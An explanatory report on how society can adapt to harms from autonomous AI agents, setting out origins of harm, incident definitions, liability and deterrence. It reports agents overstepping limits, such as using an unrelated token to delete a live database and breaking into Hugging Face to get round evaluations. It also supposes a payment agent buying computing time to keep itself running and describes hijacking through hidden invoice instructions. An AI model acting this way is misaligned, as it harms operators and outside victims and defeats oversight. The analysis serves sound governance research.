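# Societal adaptation to harms caused by autonomous AI agents

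## What societal adaptation is, and what changes when an AI agent does the harm

Societal adaptation to AI means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking the existence and spread of that capability as given. Examples include spam filters that catch machine-written fraud, laws against such fraud, and insurance that pays the victims, none of which alters the AI system that wrote the message. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea and contrasts it with capability-modifying interventions, which change what developers build or who gets access to it. These interventions include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages.

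Climate policy draws the same line. Cutting emissions tackles the problem at its source, and building flood defences reduces the damage from the warming that happens anyway. A companion essay by one of the paper's authors, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds the case of road safety: deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts and airbags but also to speed limits, safety campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. (An airbag is a change to the car itself, so this comparison separates the two approaches less cleanly than the climate one does.)

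The main argument for adaptation is that controlling AI capabilities has limits. Control gets harder as more people become able to build capable models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020; two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Small teams can strip the safeguards from downloadable models cheaply. Restrictions also affect legitimate users, since removing virology from a model's training makes it less useful to medical students as well as bioterrorists. Bernardi and colleagues still regard capability modification as crucial, and they warn that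 adaptation guarantees nothing and does not justify risk-taking by developers.

### The causal chain

The framework divides the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to a particular person.

A developer builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages (development), and the model becomes available to many people (diffusion). A cybercriminal then uses it to automate messages to a company's staff, hoping to reach sensitive information. The initial harm occurs if he gains access. The impact is the harm that follows. For example, he might sell an arms manufacturer's documents to a state, which could use them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, leading to more deaths.

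Capability-modifying interventions act just before the first two steps. Adaptation acts just before each of the other three.

Avoidance makes the harmful action less likely. One way is to make the action harder, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details out of criminals' reach. The other is to threaten credible punishment. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Punishment counts as avoidance, even though a court acts only after the crime, because the threat of it can deter criminals beforehand if they consider the penalty.

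Defence means trying to stop a harmful action, once taken, from causing its initial harm. The company can install tools that flag suspicious messages and train its staff to spot phishing. It can also restrict sensitive files to a few employees, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

Remedy reduces the damage after the initial harm. For the theft, the paper suggests that the company could keep false documents on its servers to mislead the foreign buyer of the stolen documents. A government could also discourage staff with hands-on knowledge from working for the buyer, who often needs such knowledge to understand the documents. The companion essay uses an ordinary financial scam as its example, where the remedy is insurance or compensation for the people who lost money.

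The false documents have to be in place before the theft, while the court acts after it. A measure's label depends on where in the chain it has its effect, regardless of when somebody takes it.

Identifying the steps takes some judgement. Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as roughly an event that would, by default, leave someone worse off or violate a right, and they concede that the choice of event is fairly open in accidents. Suppose a piece of software wrongly deletes a customer database. Restoring a backup is a remedy if the initial harm is the deletion, but a quick restoration counts as defence if the initial harm is the first customer's failed order. When software acts by itself, the first harmful event is the more useful choice because it separates two easily confused questions, whether anyone could have stopped the action and whether anyone could undo it.

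The authors offer all this as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim that any particular measure works.

### Agents, operators and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. Casper and Mindermann see agents' ability to act directly on the systems they connect to as the important difference from earlier generative models. A chatbot can draft a phishing message for a criminal to send, whereas an agent with a mailbox and a web browser could look up the target, write and send the message, and log in with the password that comes back.

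An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can set its permissions, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Often they are the same, but a travel company that runs a booking agent for its customers is an operator with many principals. The word "principal" comes from agency law, in which the "agent" is a person or firm that acts for someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under the common law a principal can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. A principal who doesn't operate the AI agent they use may have to ask someone else to revoke its authority.

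The word "use" in the third step of the chain fits agents badly because it implies a user. Bernardi and colleagues say in a footnote that "operation" would be the more general term, because some cases of loss of control over AI need not involve a user. They also mean the framework to cover unintended harm. But their worked example of losing control concerns institutions that gradually hand decisions over to AI, rather than an agent that commits a specific wrong.

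In a variant of the phishing example, an AI agent does the deceiving. A sales manager asks the agent to find out what a competitor charges. Nobody tells it to deceive anyone. The agent writes to one of the competitor's employees, poses as the IT department and obtains a password.

Much of the framework still applies when an AI agent does the harm. The spam filter works on the message, whoever or whatever wrote it, and a colleague must still approve access to the price list. Hiding staff contact details still makes the attack harder, and compensation still helps the victim, provided somebody pays it. The framework also covers an agent's permissions, because avoidance includes limiting the AI system's access to the resources an action requires. An operator who gives the agent no way to send outside email is practising deterrence by denial, and doesn't need to know the agent's motives to do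 so.

It is harder to decide whom to punish, because the manager did not intend a crime and it is not obvious what punishment criminal law could be used to threaten the agent with. The answer depends largely on whether the harm began with a person's malice, careless delegation or the agent's own choice of goal.

### What the framework assumes about a wrongdoer

Bernardi and colleagues make unstated assumptions about who does the harm in their phishing example. The cybercriminal is an ordinary human being, and at least four of his traits make him easier to deal with.

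1. He is one person, and investigators can in principle find him. Behind an autonomous agent there may be no human operator, or no owner whom anyone can identify, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.
2. He fears punishment. An AI agent does not by default value money or personal freedom, according to *Governing AI Agents*, which leaves it unclear what a fine or a prison sentence would take away.
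3. He works at human speed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an agent acts at machine speed across many instances, so that the person responsible for it cannot supervise each act.
4. He cannot copy himself. If the authorities punish one agent's ID, someone can create a new instance with a new ID to commit the same crime, an objection that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises against treating agents as punishable.

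Each of these points is only a possibility. For example, if a bank runs an agent on its own servers and logs every step, anyone can find the operator. The second point is also disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that penalties work through fear and pain, and replies that agents are defined by their pursuit of goals, whether or not they feel anything when a goal is thwarted. If that is right, a penalty that reliably blocks an agent's goal might influence the agent even if it feels no fear.

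How much each assumption matters also depends on the response to the harm. Deterrence by punishment works only if the wrongdoer can be found and fears being punished. Defence requires neither, though some defences work less well against a fast attacker. For example, a colleague who approves each request for a sensitive file can properly check ten requests a day, but not ten thousand. Copying matters most when the response is to remove the attacker, because a copy can continue the attack.

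The assumption of a single wrongdoer can also fail when harm arises from interactions between machines. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a growing class of these interactions, in which harm may occur without direct human intervention. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that society should become more resilient to harms that emerge when AI systems, people and institutions interact, and that delegating an action should not erase human or institutional responsibility. That principle seems right, but it is of limited help to a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm.

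Existing law shares many of these assumptions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points to the "reasonable person" against whom courts measure negligence and the "guilty mind" that most criminal offences require. It also notes that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, whose capabilities exceed any individual's. Unlike AI agents, however, corporations and governments are made up of people.

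### How mature the measures are

The evidence that adaptation works is weak, even against human wrongdoers. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to societal resilience, which they define as a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep its vital functions going, recover and adapt. Their "adapt" is narrower than adaptation as described above, covering only changes that leave a society less vulnerable next time. They judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

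Adaptation is most advanced in cybersecurity, where incident response protocols are relatively mature. The chapter lists familiar measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and offline backups, which let a company rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. These should also help against agents, because they depend little on who is attacking. Tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. For most measures, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of effectiveness in an AI context, and the examples in their table come from risks that did not involve AI.

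That table has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, which are largely things people do on purpose. It has no row for agents that cause harm unprompted. The nearest entry is human-in-the-loop design, listed among the general measures as a way to keep critical functions going when AI systems fail through attack, error or unexpected behaviour, but this depends on a human who can keep up with the system.

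Casper and Mindermann report more activity on agents specifically. Their 2026 edition made societal resilience a separate pillar of AI safety research, arguing that growing misuse and malfunction showed that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. The evidence for these principles varies considerably and is weakest for multi-agent systems and their supply chains. Casper and Mindermann describe the governance of agents as only just beginning.

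Money is one constraint on adaptation. The UK government's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total grants for projects that safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is far larger than those grants, but it also covers causes other than technical solutions to AI resilience. Time may be a harder constraint. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, looks for responses, implements them, and measures whether they work. With smoking, the measures that reduced the harm came decades after it was widely understood.

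Several kinds of evidence bear on how well the cycle works with agents, but they don't all address the same question. Legal and conceptual arguments can show that a threat of punishment has no one to deter, but not how often that happens. Experiments show what agents do in situations that researchers built, and tests of identifiers, shutdown tools and rollback show whether a design works on the cases its makers tried. Market records cover automated decisions with real money at stake. The incidents of 2026 involved real agents and real victims, but researchers can study only the cases that someone noticed and disclosed, and incident counts leave out the same cases. Planning exercises about agents that no one controls record how officials and experts expect to respond.

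## Sorting agent harms by where they originate

An AI agent can cause harm because someone wants it to, because someone delegated a task badly or the agent carried it out badly, or because the agent pursued an aim that nobody gave it. These origins differ in who wanted the outcome, who gave the instruction, and whether the agent departed from it.

- **Malicious use:** a person wanted the harmful outcome and directed the agent towards it, and the agent followed that direction.
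- **Faulty delegation:** nobody wanted the outcome. Someone gave the agent a legitimate task, and the agent caused the harm while trying to carry it out.
- **Self-originated goal:** no person wanted the outcome, and the agent departed from its instructions to pursue an aim or subgoal that no operator, user or attacker had given it.

An agent has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some result, whether or not it has anything like a desire.

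It is often hard to tell whether an agent departed from its instructions, because agents set themselves subgoals all the time. Respondents to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, disagreed about whether AI has goals of its own. One said it does not and attributed harm to human values imprinted in the model. Another cited a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, presumably as one item on a checklist it had written for itself, and called that an AI goal in conflict with a human one.

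The second expert's standard would count almost every agent error as self-originated, since agents write their own checklists for most long tasks. A more useful test is whether the person who gave the instruction would recognise the subgoal as part of the job. Deleting an old table is an ordinary step in moving to a new database, so deleting the wrong one is faulty delegation. If the agent copied the database to an outside server to keep a version for itself, that would be a self-originated goal.

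Some cases are borderline. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent was apparently still trying to do its job, but nobody had given it the token for that purpose.

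### One payment, three origins

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account.

In one version, a thief logs in with an employee's stolen password and tells the agent to pay an account he controls. In another, a manager tells the agent to "pay Harlow the balance". The company's records list two suppliers called Harlow, and the agent pays the one the company owes nothing. In the last version, the manager asks the agent to finish the month's payments. The agent is running out of computing time, so it sends $40,000 to a cloud company for enough credit to run for another year.

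| | Useful in every version | Thief | Two Harlows | Computing credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Cap what the agent can spend | Protect passwords; threaten punishment | Give each supplier a unique number; make the agent ask when two records match | Block purchases of services; restrict the agent to existing invoices |
| Defence | Hold large payments until a person approves them | Phone the employee whose login made the request | Show the approver what the company owes each Harlow | Show the approver the invoice itself, not the agent's summary of it |
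| Remedy | Ask the bank to recall the payment; insure against the loss | Freeze the thief's account; change the password | Ask the other Harlow for the money; correct the records | Ask for a refund; suspend the agent and look for other purchases |

The measures that help in every version act on the payment itself. For example, Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, recommends in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* that a person explicitly approve any step that moves money. An operator can adopt that rule without predicting which kind of failure will come first.

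Even so, a general measure can work much better against harms from one origin than from another. A list of approved accounts would block the thief, and also the cloud provider unless the company already buys computing from it. The list would not help with the two Harlows, because both are on it. Requiring confirmation from the person who gave the instruction would probably solve the Harlow problem, but it would not stop the thief, who would confirm the instruction.

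Punishment depends most on where the harm originates. The threat of prison might deter the thief. Nobody meant any harm in the case of the two Harlows, but the prospect of bearing the loss gives the company a reason to keep tidier records. That prospect could also lead the company to restrict what the agent can buy, whether or not a penalty could influence the agent itself.

The bank statement looks much the same in all three versions, which is a good reason to sort harms by cause. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) does this for tests of agent safety. It classifies a transfer to the wrong account as tool misuse if the agent misunderstood or made up a detail, but puts it in another category if an attacker caused it. It describes such mistaken details as the most common failure in carrying out a plan. It also cites Ruan and colleagues, who found in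 2024 that even the safest agent they tested had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time.

A measure that reduces harms from one origin can increase harms from another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI pursue its users' goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They have far more capable systems in mind, but the payment agent could have the same problem on a small scale. If its developer trained it to do exactly what the logged-in user asks, it would be less likely to buy itself computing time but more likely to obey the thief. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff is avoidable in principle. A spending cap, for example, helps against both kinds of harm.

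### Cases that fit badly

An attacker can direct an agent without logging in, for example by sending the company an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay a new account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an agent may take in. This is malicious use, because a person wanted the theft and gave the instruction that the agent followed. However, it requires different defenses from those against a stolen password. The company needs an agent that can distinguish the contents of an invoice from instructions it should follow, or one that cannot pay new accounts at all.

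Other researchers sort hijacking differently. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides agent harms by the operator's intent and counts a hijacked agent as a source of unintentional harm, since the company running it is innocent. This suits the paper's purpose of tracing agents to their operators, because an innocent operator won't try to defeat the trace. *JANUS* (2026), which sorts training examples for agent safety, puts planted instructions in a separate category called "environment-originated" risks. Its "agent-originated" risks include mishandled ambiguous instructions, so the example of the two Harlows would fall there.

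Agents can also cheat on a legitimate task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents reached Hugging Face while looking for information to help them finish the tasks or get around the evaluation. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

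OpenAI had therefore asked the agents to hack, but not to attack another company. The break-in was a self-originated subgoal, which the agents adopted to reach a goal OpenAI had assigned. It was also faulty delegation, because OpenAI set tasks that the agents could not properly complete and left a weakness through which they could reach the internet. Both origins are worth recording because they call for different measures. Achievable tasks would have given the agents less reason to cheat, and a properly sealed test environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever goals the agents pursued.

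Finally, harm can occur even when no single agent does anything wrong. Imagine that a thousand companies tell their agents to keep the firm's cash safe. A rumour spreads about a small bank, all the agents withdraw their companies' money within a minute, and the bank fails. Each instruction was reasonable and each agent followed it, so none of the three origins fits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls such harms structural, meaning that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. Useful measures, such as a temporary halt on withdrawals, would come from the bank and its regulator.

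Agents may make such events more likely. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that agents with similar training tend to act alike, and that they act faster than people and without human involvement. It also describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

### Official and laboratory categories

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They group risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because measures against bad people differ from measures against a badly behaved AI system. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

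Shah and colleagues would probably class the thief as misuse, the two Harlows as a mistake and the computing credit as misalignment. Their categories depend on what the system knew, in a sense broad enough to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, whereas the three origins depend on what somebody told the agent to do. An investigator can often check those instructions in a log, although logs rarely record the limits that everyone took for granted.

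Shah and colleagues say their areas overlap and don't cover everything. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. But by "severe" they mean harmful to humanity as a whole, and a lot of damage is less serious than that. *How are AI agents used?* cites cases in which deployed agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

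The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and likewise allows for overlap. Its malfunctions category covers both faulty delegation and goals that originate with the agent. It would therefore include both the two Harlows and the computing credit, although tidier supplier records would prevent only the Harlow case.

At a workshop on incident response, NIST proposed an even simpler division between attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may split its main guidance this way. A hijacked agent fits both categories because someone has attacked it and is using it to carry out another attack.

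### Control incidents and near-misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a narrower category called an "SI control incident". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The definitions accompany ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

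"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. An agent that obeys hidden text in an invoice is therefore "instructed", as is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, even though the operator gave no such instruction. The definition depends on whether "the agent itself departed from its mandate", as an analysis in the National Law Review puts it, and a hijacked agent is carrying out an attacker's orders. US law also already covers such attacks in its definition of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted.

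The theft of the $40,000 would not be a control incident, because the thief directed it. The purchase of computing credit probably would be, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. If the company's spending cap had stopped the purchase, it would more likely be a near-miss. Paying the wrong Harlow is harder to classify. A mix-up within the agent's authority breaches no limit, but the payment could count as a control incident if the company had told the agent to verify every account and the agent skipped the check.

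The definition of a control incident includes actions that affect nobody outside the operator, but it will not cover what happened to many victims of agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out hijacked agents and that the practices address laboratories rather than the organisations their agents harm. The gap could matter in practice if the definitions shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, as the National Law Review analysis predicts. For example, a supplier whose contract required it to report only "control incidents" could argue that it need not report a hijacking.

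### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Critics object that talk of agents going "rogue" excuses the companies that made them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in risk making OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on the model's behaviour. They want investigators to examine the environment's design and management's decisions. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes a related point about other incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which its agents accessed government databases. He thinks OpenAI failed to predict these actions and doesn't appear to have restricted them.

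Where a harm originated and who must answer for it are separate questions. If a dog bites a visitor, knowing whether the owner ordered the attack, left the gate open or had no warning helps prevent the next bite, but the owner may have to pay in each case. When Chocron and colleagues call a harm unintentional, they describe what the operator wanted and leave open whether the operator is responsible. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a panel reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, that lawyers will pursue companies rather than models.

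This reply is mostly right, but origin can still affect liability. Keith reports that the panellists expected liability to be harder to establish when nobody intended the harmful action, and that criminal liability generally requires a particular state of mind. A company can therefore benefit from describing its own carelessness as an agent's choice, so the critics are right to be suspicious.

Some of them go further and deny that agents meaningfully depart from their instructions. Montel told TechRadar that a misbehaving agent is almost always doing precisely what its makers optimised it to do. But he warns companies never to assume that a model will follow an instruction to stay off external networks. An agent can do what its training rewarded and still disobey its operator, so the operator needs to plan for disobedience, whatever people call it.

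### What a victim can know at the time

In the payment example, the victim also runs the agent. The victim can read the instruction, see which login issued it, and compare both with what the agent did, so it has a fair chance of working out where the harm originated within hours.

Outside victims know much less. Hugging Face did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's when it announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", as Straight Arrow reports. Chocron and colleagues explain that this is typical because the victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic. The company that hosts the model sees the requests to it and the customer account behind them, but not what the agent did elsewhere. Hugging Face learned the source only when it and OpenAI connected their investigations.

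Even after finding the operator, investigators need the agent's instructions and a record of its steps to establish where the harm originated. The operator or the model's host usually holds these. The Mitiga executive advises victims to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence, and to rely on logs that the agent cannot alter. These logs may be deleted too soon. Organisations typically keep them for 90 days, he writes in TechRadar, but OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Re-running the agent may not help, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the NIST workshop.

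During the incident, then, a victim has to rely largely on measures that work whatever the harm's origin, such as blocking the account, revoking stolen credentials and preserving logs. Contacting the operator is riskier because, although an innocent operator can switch the agent off, a malicious one can destroy the evidence. Chocron and colleagues' tracing proposal avoids this risk by sending the tracing request to the model's host, which would keep it secret from the operator.

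## Legal theory: whether liability and punishment can deter

A threat of punishment deters a calculating wrongdoer only if the act is likely to cost more than it brings in. In the simplest economic model of crime, the threat works when

gain < probability of being traced × sanction

The sanction counts only up to the value of the wrongdoer's assets, because a court can't collect more than that. "Traced" means that someone has noticed the harm, found the person responsible and proved it.

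Take a fraud that brings in $10,000 and carries a fine of $100,000.

| Chance of being traced | Most a court can collect | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 20% | $30,000 (all the fraudster owns) | $6,000 | No |

If the court can collect the whole fine, the chance of tracing has to exceed 10% for the fine to deter. For a fraudster who owns only $30,000, it has to exceed a third. Lawmakers can make up for poor tracing with bigger fines, but only against people who can pay them. If the chance of tracing were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $200,000, and it would not deter anyone who owns less than that. Prison avoids this problem for human beings, who can lose years of freedom even if they have no money.

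Deterrence by denial makes the act harder or less rewarding instead of increasing the expected penalty. If the fraudster's bank caps transfers at $4,000, a 5% chance of tracing is enough to deter them, because the expected penalty of $5,000 exceeds the gain (provided the fraudster can't send three transfers). The cap also limits the damage from an agent that no fine could influence.

The calculation is slightly different for carelessness, because a careless company gains nothing from the harm itself but saves money by skipping precautions. Suppose checking an agent's work costs $5,000, and without the checks there is a one in ten chance of an accident that causes $100,000 in damages. If victims always trace the accident to the company, its expected liability without the checks is $10,000, so the checks are worth buying. If they trace it only one time in five, the expected liability falls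 to $2,000 and the company saves money by skipping the checks.

The model assumes that someone makes this calculation, at least roughly. With an AI agent, that could be the person who set it to work or the agent itself. Legal scholars disagree about whether threatening the person with liability or punishment is enough to deter harm.

### Liability for the people behind agents

Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, so a company might escape them by handing a job to software, which has no intentions. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes closing this gap with two methods that courts already use on people. A court can ascribe an intention, as it does when someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow. It can also ignore intentions and ask whether the conduct met an objective standard, such as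 reasonable care. Under the proposal, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to objective standards.

Ayres and Balkin argue that software shouldn't get the leniency the law sometimes gives people. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, because fear of lawsuits would otherwise silence honest critics. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect. But liability can discourage people from building programs, which is a reason to prefer a standard of reasonable care to automatic liability for every error.

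Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to hold a person or company liable for what an AI agent does. In the case of the sales agent that posed as a competitor's IT department to get a password, the company that used it could be liable because the agent was acting on its behalf. The company could also be liable for its own carelessness, for instance if it gave the agent an email account and never looked at what it sent, and the developer could be liable for a defective design. Finally, a business that hosts the agent for others to use could be liable if it ignored a foreseeable risk. In all three cases, replacing an employee with an AI agent should not lower the duty of care. However, Ayres and Balkin work through only defamation and copyright in detail, and both concern what a model writes rather than what an agent does.

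With so many possible defendants, each can blame the others or the agent. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, warns in *Governing AI Agents* that applying agency law naively would make this worse. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has, so operators could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. Kolt suggests allocating liability instead according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had money and technical staff.

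Both criteria fit the deterrence model, because threatening someone who couldn't have prevented the harm, or who has no money, achieves little. But the person who meets one criterion may not meet the other. Suppose a two-person firm gives an agent access to its customers' bank accounts. The firm was best placed to prevent a theft but can't pay for one, whereas the model's developer can pay but may never have heard of the firm. Making the developer pay would compensate the customers, but it would improve the firm's behaviour only if the developer then imposed conditions on firms that use its model.

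Kolt also doubts whether two ordinary liability rules suit AI agents. A principal who supervises an agent negligently is normally liable only for foreseeable harm, and much of what AI agents do is hard to foresee. A court could instead ask whether some serious harm was foreseeable, even if no one could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The law also expects more care from agents with special skills. Applying that rule to AI could discourage large developers from building specialised medical or financial agents, and leave the work to smaller companies that would do it less safely.

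In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They apply the factors to lawsuits that include wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider, and conclude that attributing the conduct to people achieves the practical goals that others want to achieve by giving AI legal personhood.

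California has begun to test developers' liability. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company and its models. Bonta says developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over evidence, so it doesn't establish what law OpenAI broke, if any, or what the penalty would be. The case is also an easy one for deterrence, since OpenAI is simple to find and has plenty of money.

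Bonta and more than 20 other state attorneys general have also asked Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, while President Trump has favoured a voluntary framework. Arthur Goldstuck, the head of a technology research company, told ITWeb that the only workable guardrails are those with serious consequences, such as jail. The threat of prison might well deter executives whose companies could easily afford a fine. But it would be hard to carry out, because the executives could often say truthfully that they never wanted the agent to do what it did.

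### When the operator cannot pay

If an agent causes $100,000 of damage and its operator owns $30,000, a successful lawsuit still leaves the victim $70,000 short. Liability insurance can cover the difference, and governments can make it compulsory, as most do for drivers.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen deterrence. An operator whose insurer pays for everything has less reason to be careful. But the insurer can charge more for an agent that makes payments without approval, or refuse to cover it. The operator pays the premium before anything goes wrong, so the price can encourage precautions even in a firm that could never afford the damages. For this to work, the insurer has to know which precautions reduce losses, and it has few past claims involving agents to learn from. Agents built on the same model could also fail in the same way at the same time, and an insurer can cope with a thousand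 unrelated accidents over a year much more easily than with a thousand at once.

A victim also has to know whose insurer to claim from, which isn't possible if nobody can trace the agent. A compensation fund can pay in that case. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for agents could collect a levy from developers, operators or their insurers. A flat levy would do little to deter harm, because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. The fund would exist to compensate victims, so it would need only proof that an agent caused the harm and an estimate of the loss. That proof could be difficult to get if the agent passed for a human.

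### Punishing the agent itself

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that threatening people with liability or punishment will not be enough to deter harms caused by AI agents. They imagine someone in 2030 who lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

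An investigator could ask which human, if any, was behind that agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use "thin identity" to mean tying an AI system's action to a person. A court needs thin identity to hold an operator liable, and designers of technical agent identifiers are trying to supply it. Thick identity means telling agents apart as actors in their own right, each with a stable and coherent set of goals. A court would need thick identity to penalise the agent itself.

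Arbel, Goldstein and Salib begin their case for penalising AI agents with an analogy to employment. If a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree, it may make sense to hold Walmart liable for bad supervision, but nobody would want a legal system that could punish only Walmart. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. An AI agent may likewise be better placed than its user to avoid a harm, since the user delegated the work to avoid watching every step. The analogy depends on whether the agent would respond to a penalty as the employee might. They think it would, because agents already adjust their plans when one option becomes less attractive or is blocked. Their online simulation lets readers vary the legal incentives facing language models, but the article gives no results from it.

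A penalty also has to reach the right target. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one still won't work, and the court has to treat them as a single wrongdoer. Copies of an AI agent could resemble either pair. Deleting one copy doesn't penalise an agent whose goal is for any copy to finish the job, but it might be a severe penalty for an agent whose goal is to finish the job itself.

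### How an A-corp would work

Courts can't identify an agent's goals reliably enough to sort copies this way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run.

1. A person registers the A-corp and discloses that they own it. The A-corp receives a unique number and can hold property, make contracts, and sue or face lawsuits in its own name.
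2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can act for the A-corp.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI systems. One might be able to inspect network settings without changing them, and another to spend up to $100. The manager can revoke these permissions.
4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks its digital signature, and the limits of the permission, against a public registry. A transaction outside those limits fails, like a payment above a credit card's limit.
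5. The law treats every properly signed action as the A-corp's own. The A-corp can't avoid responsibility by saying that a subordinate AI system exceeded its role.
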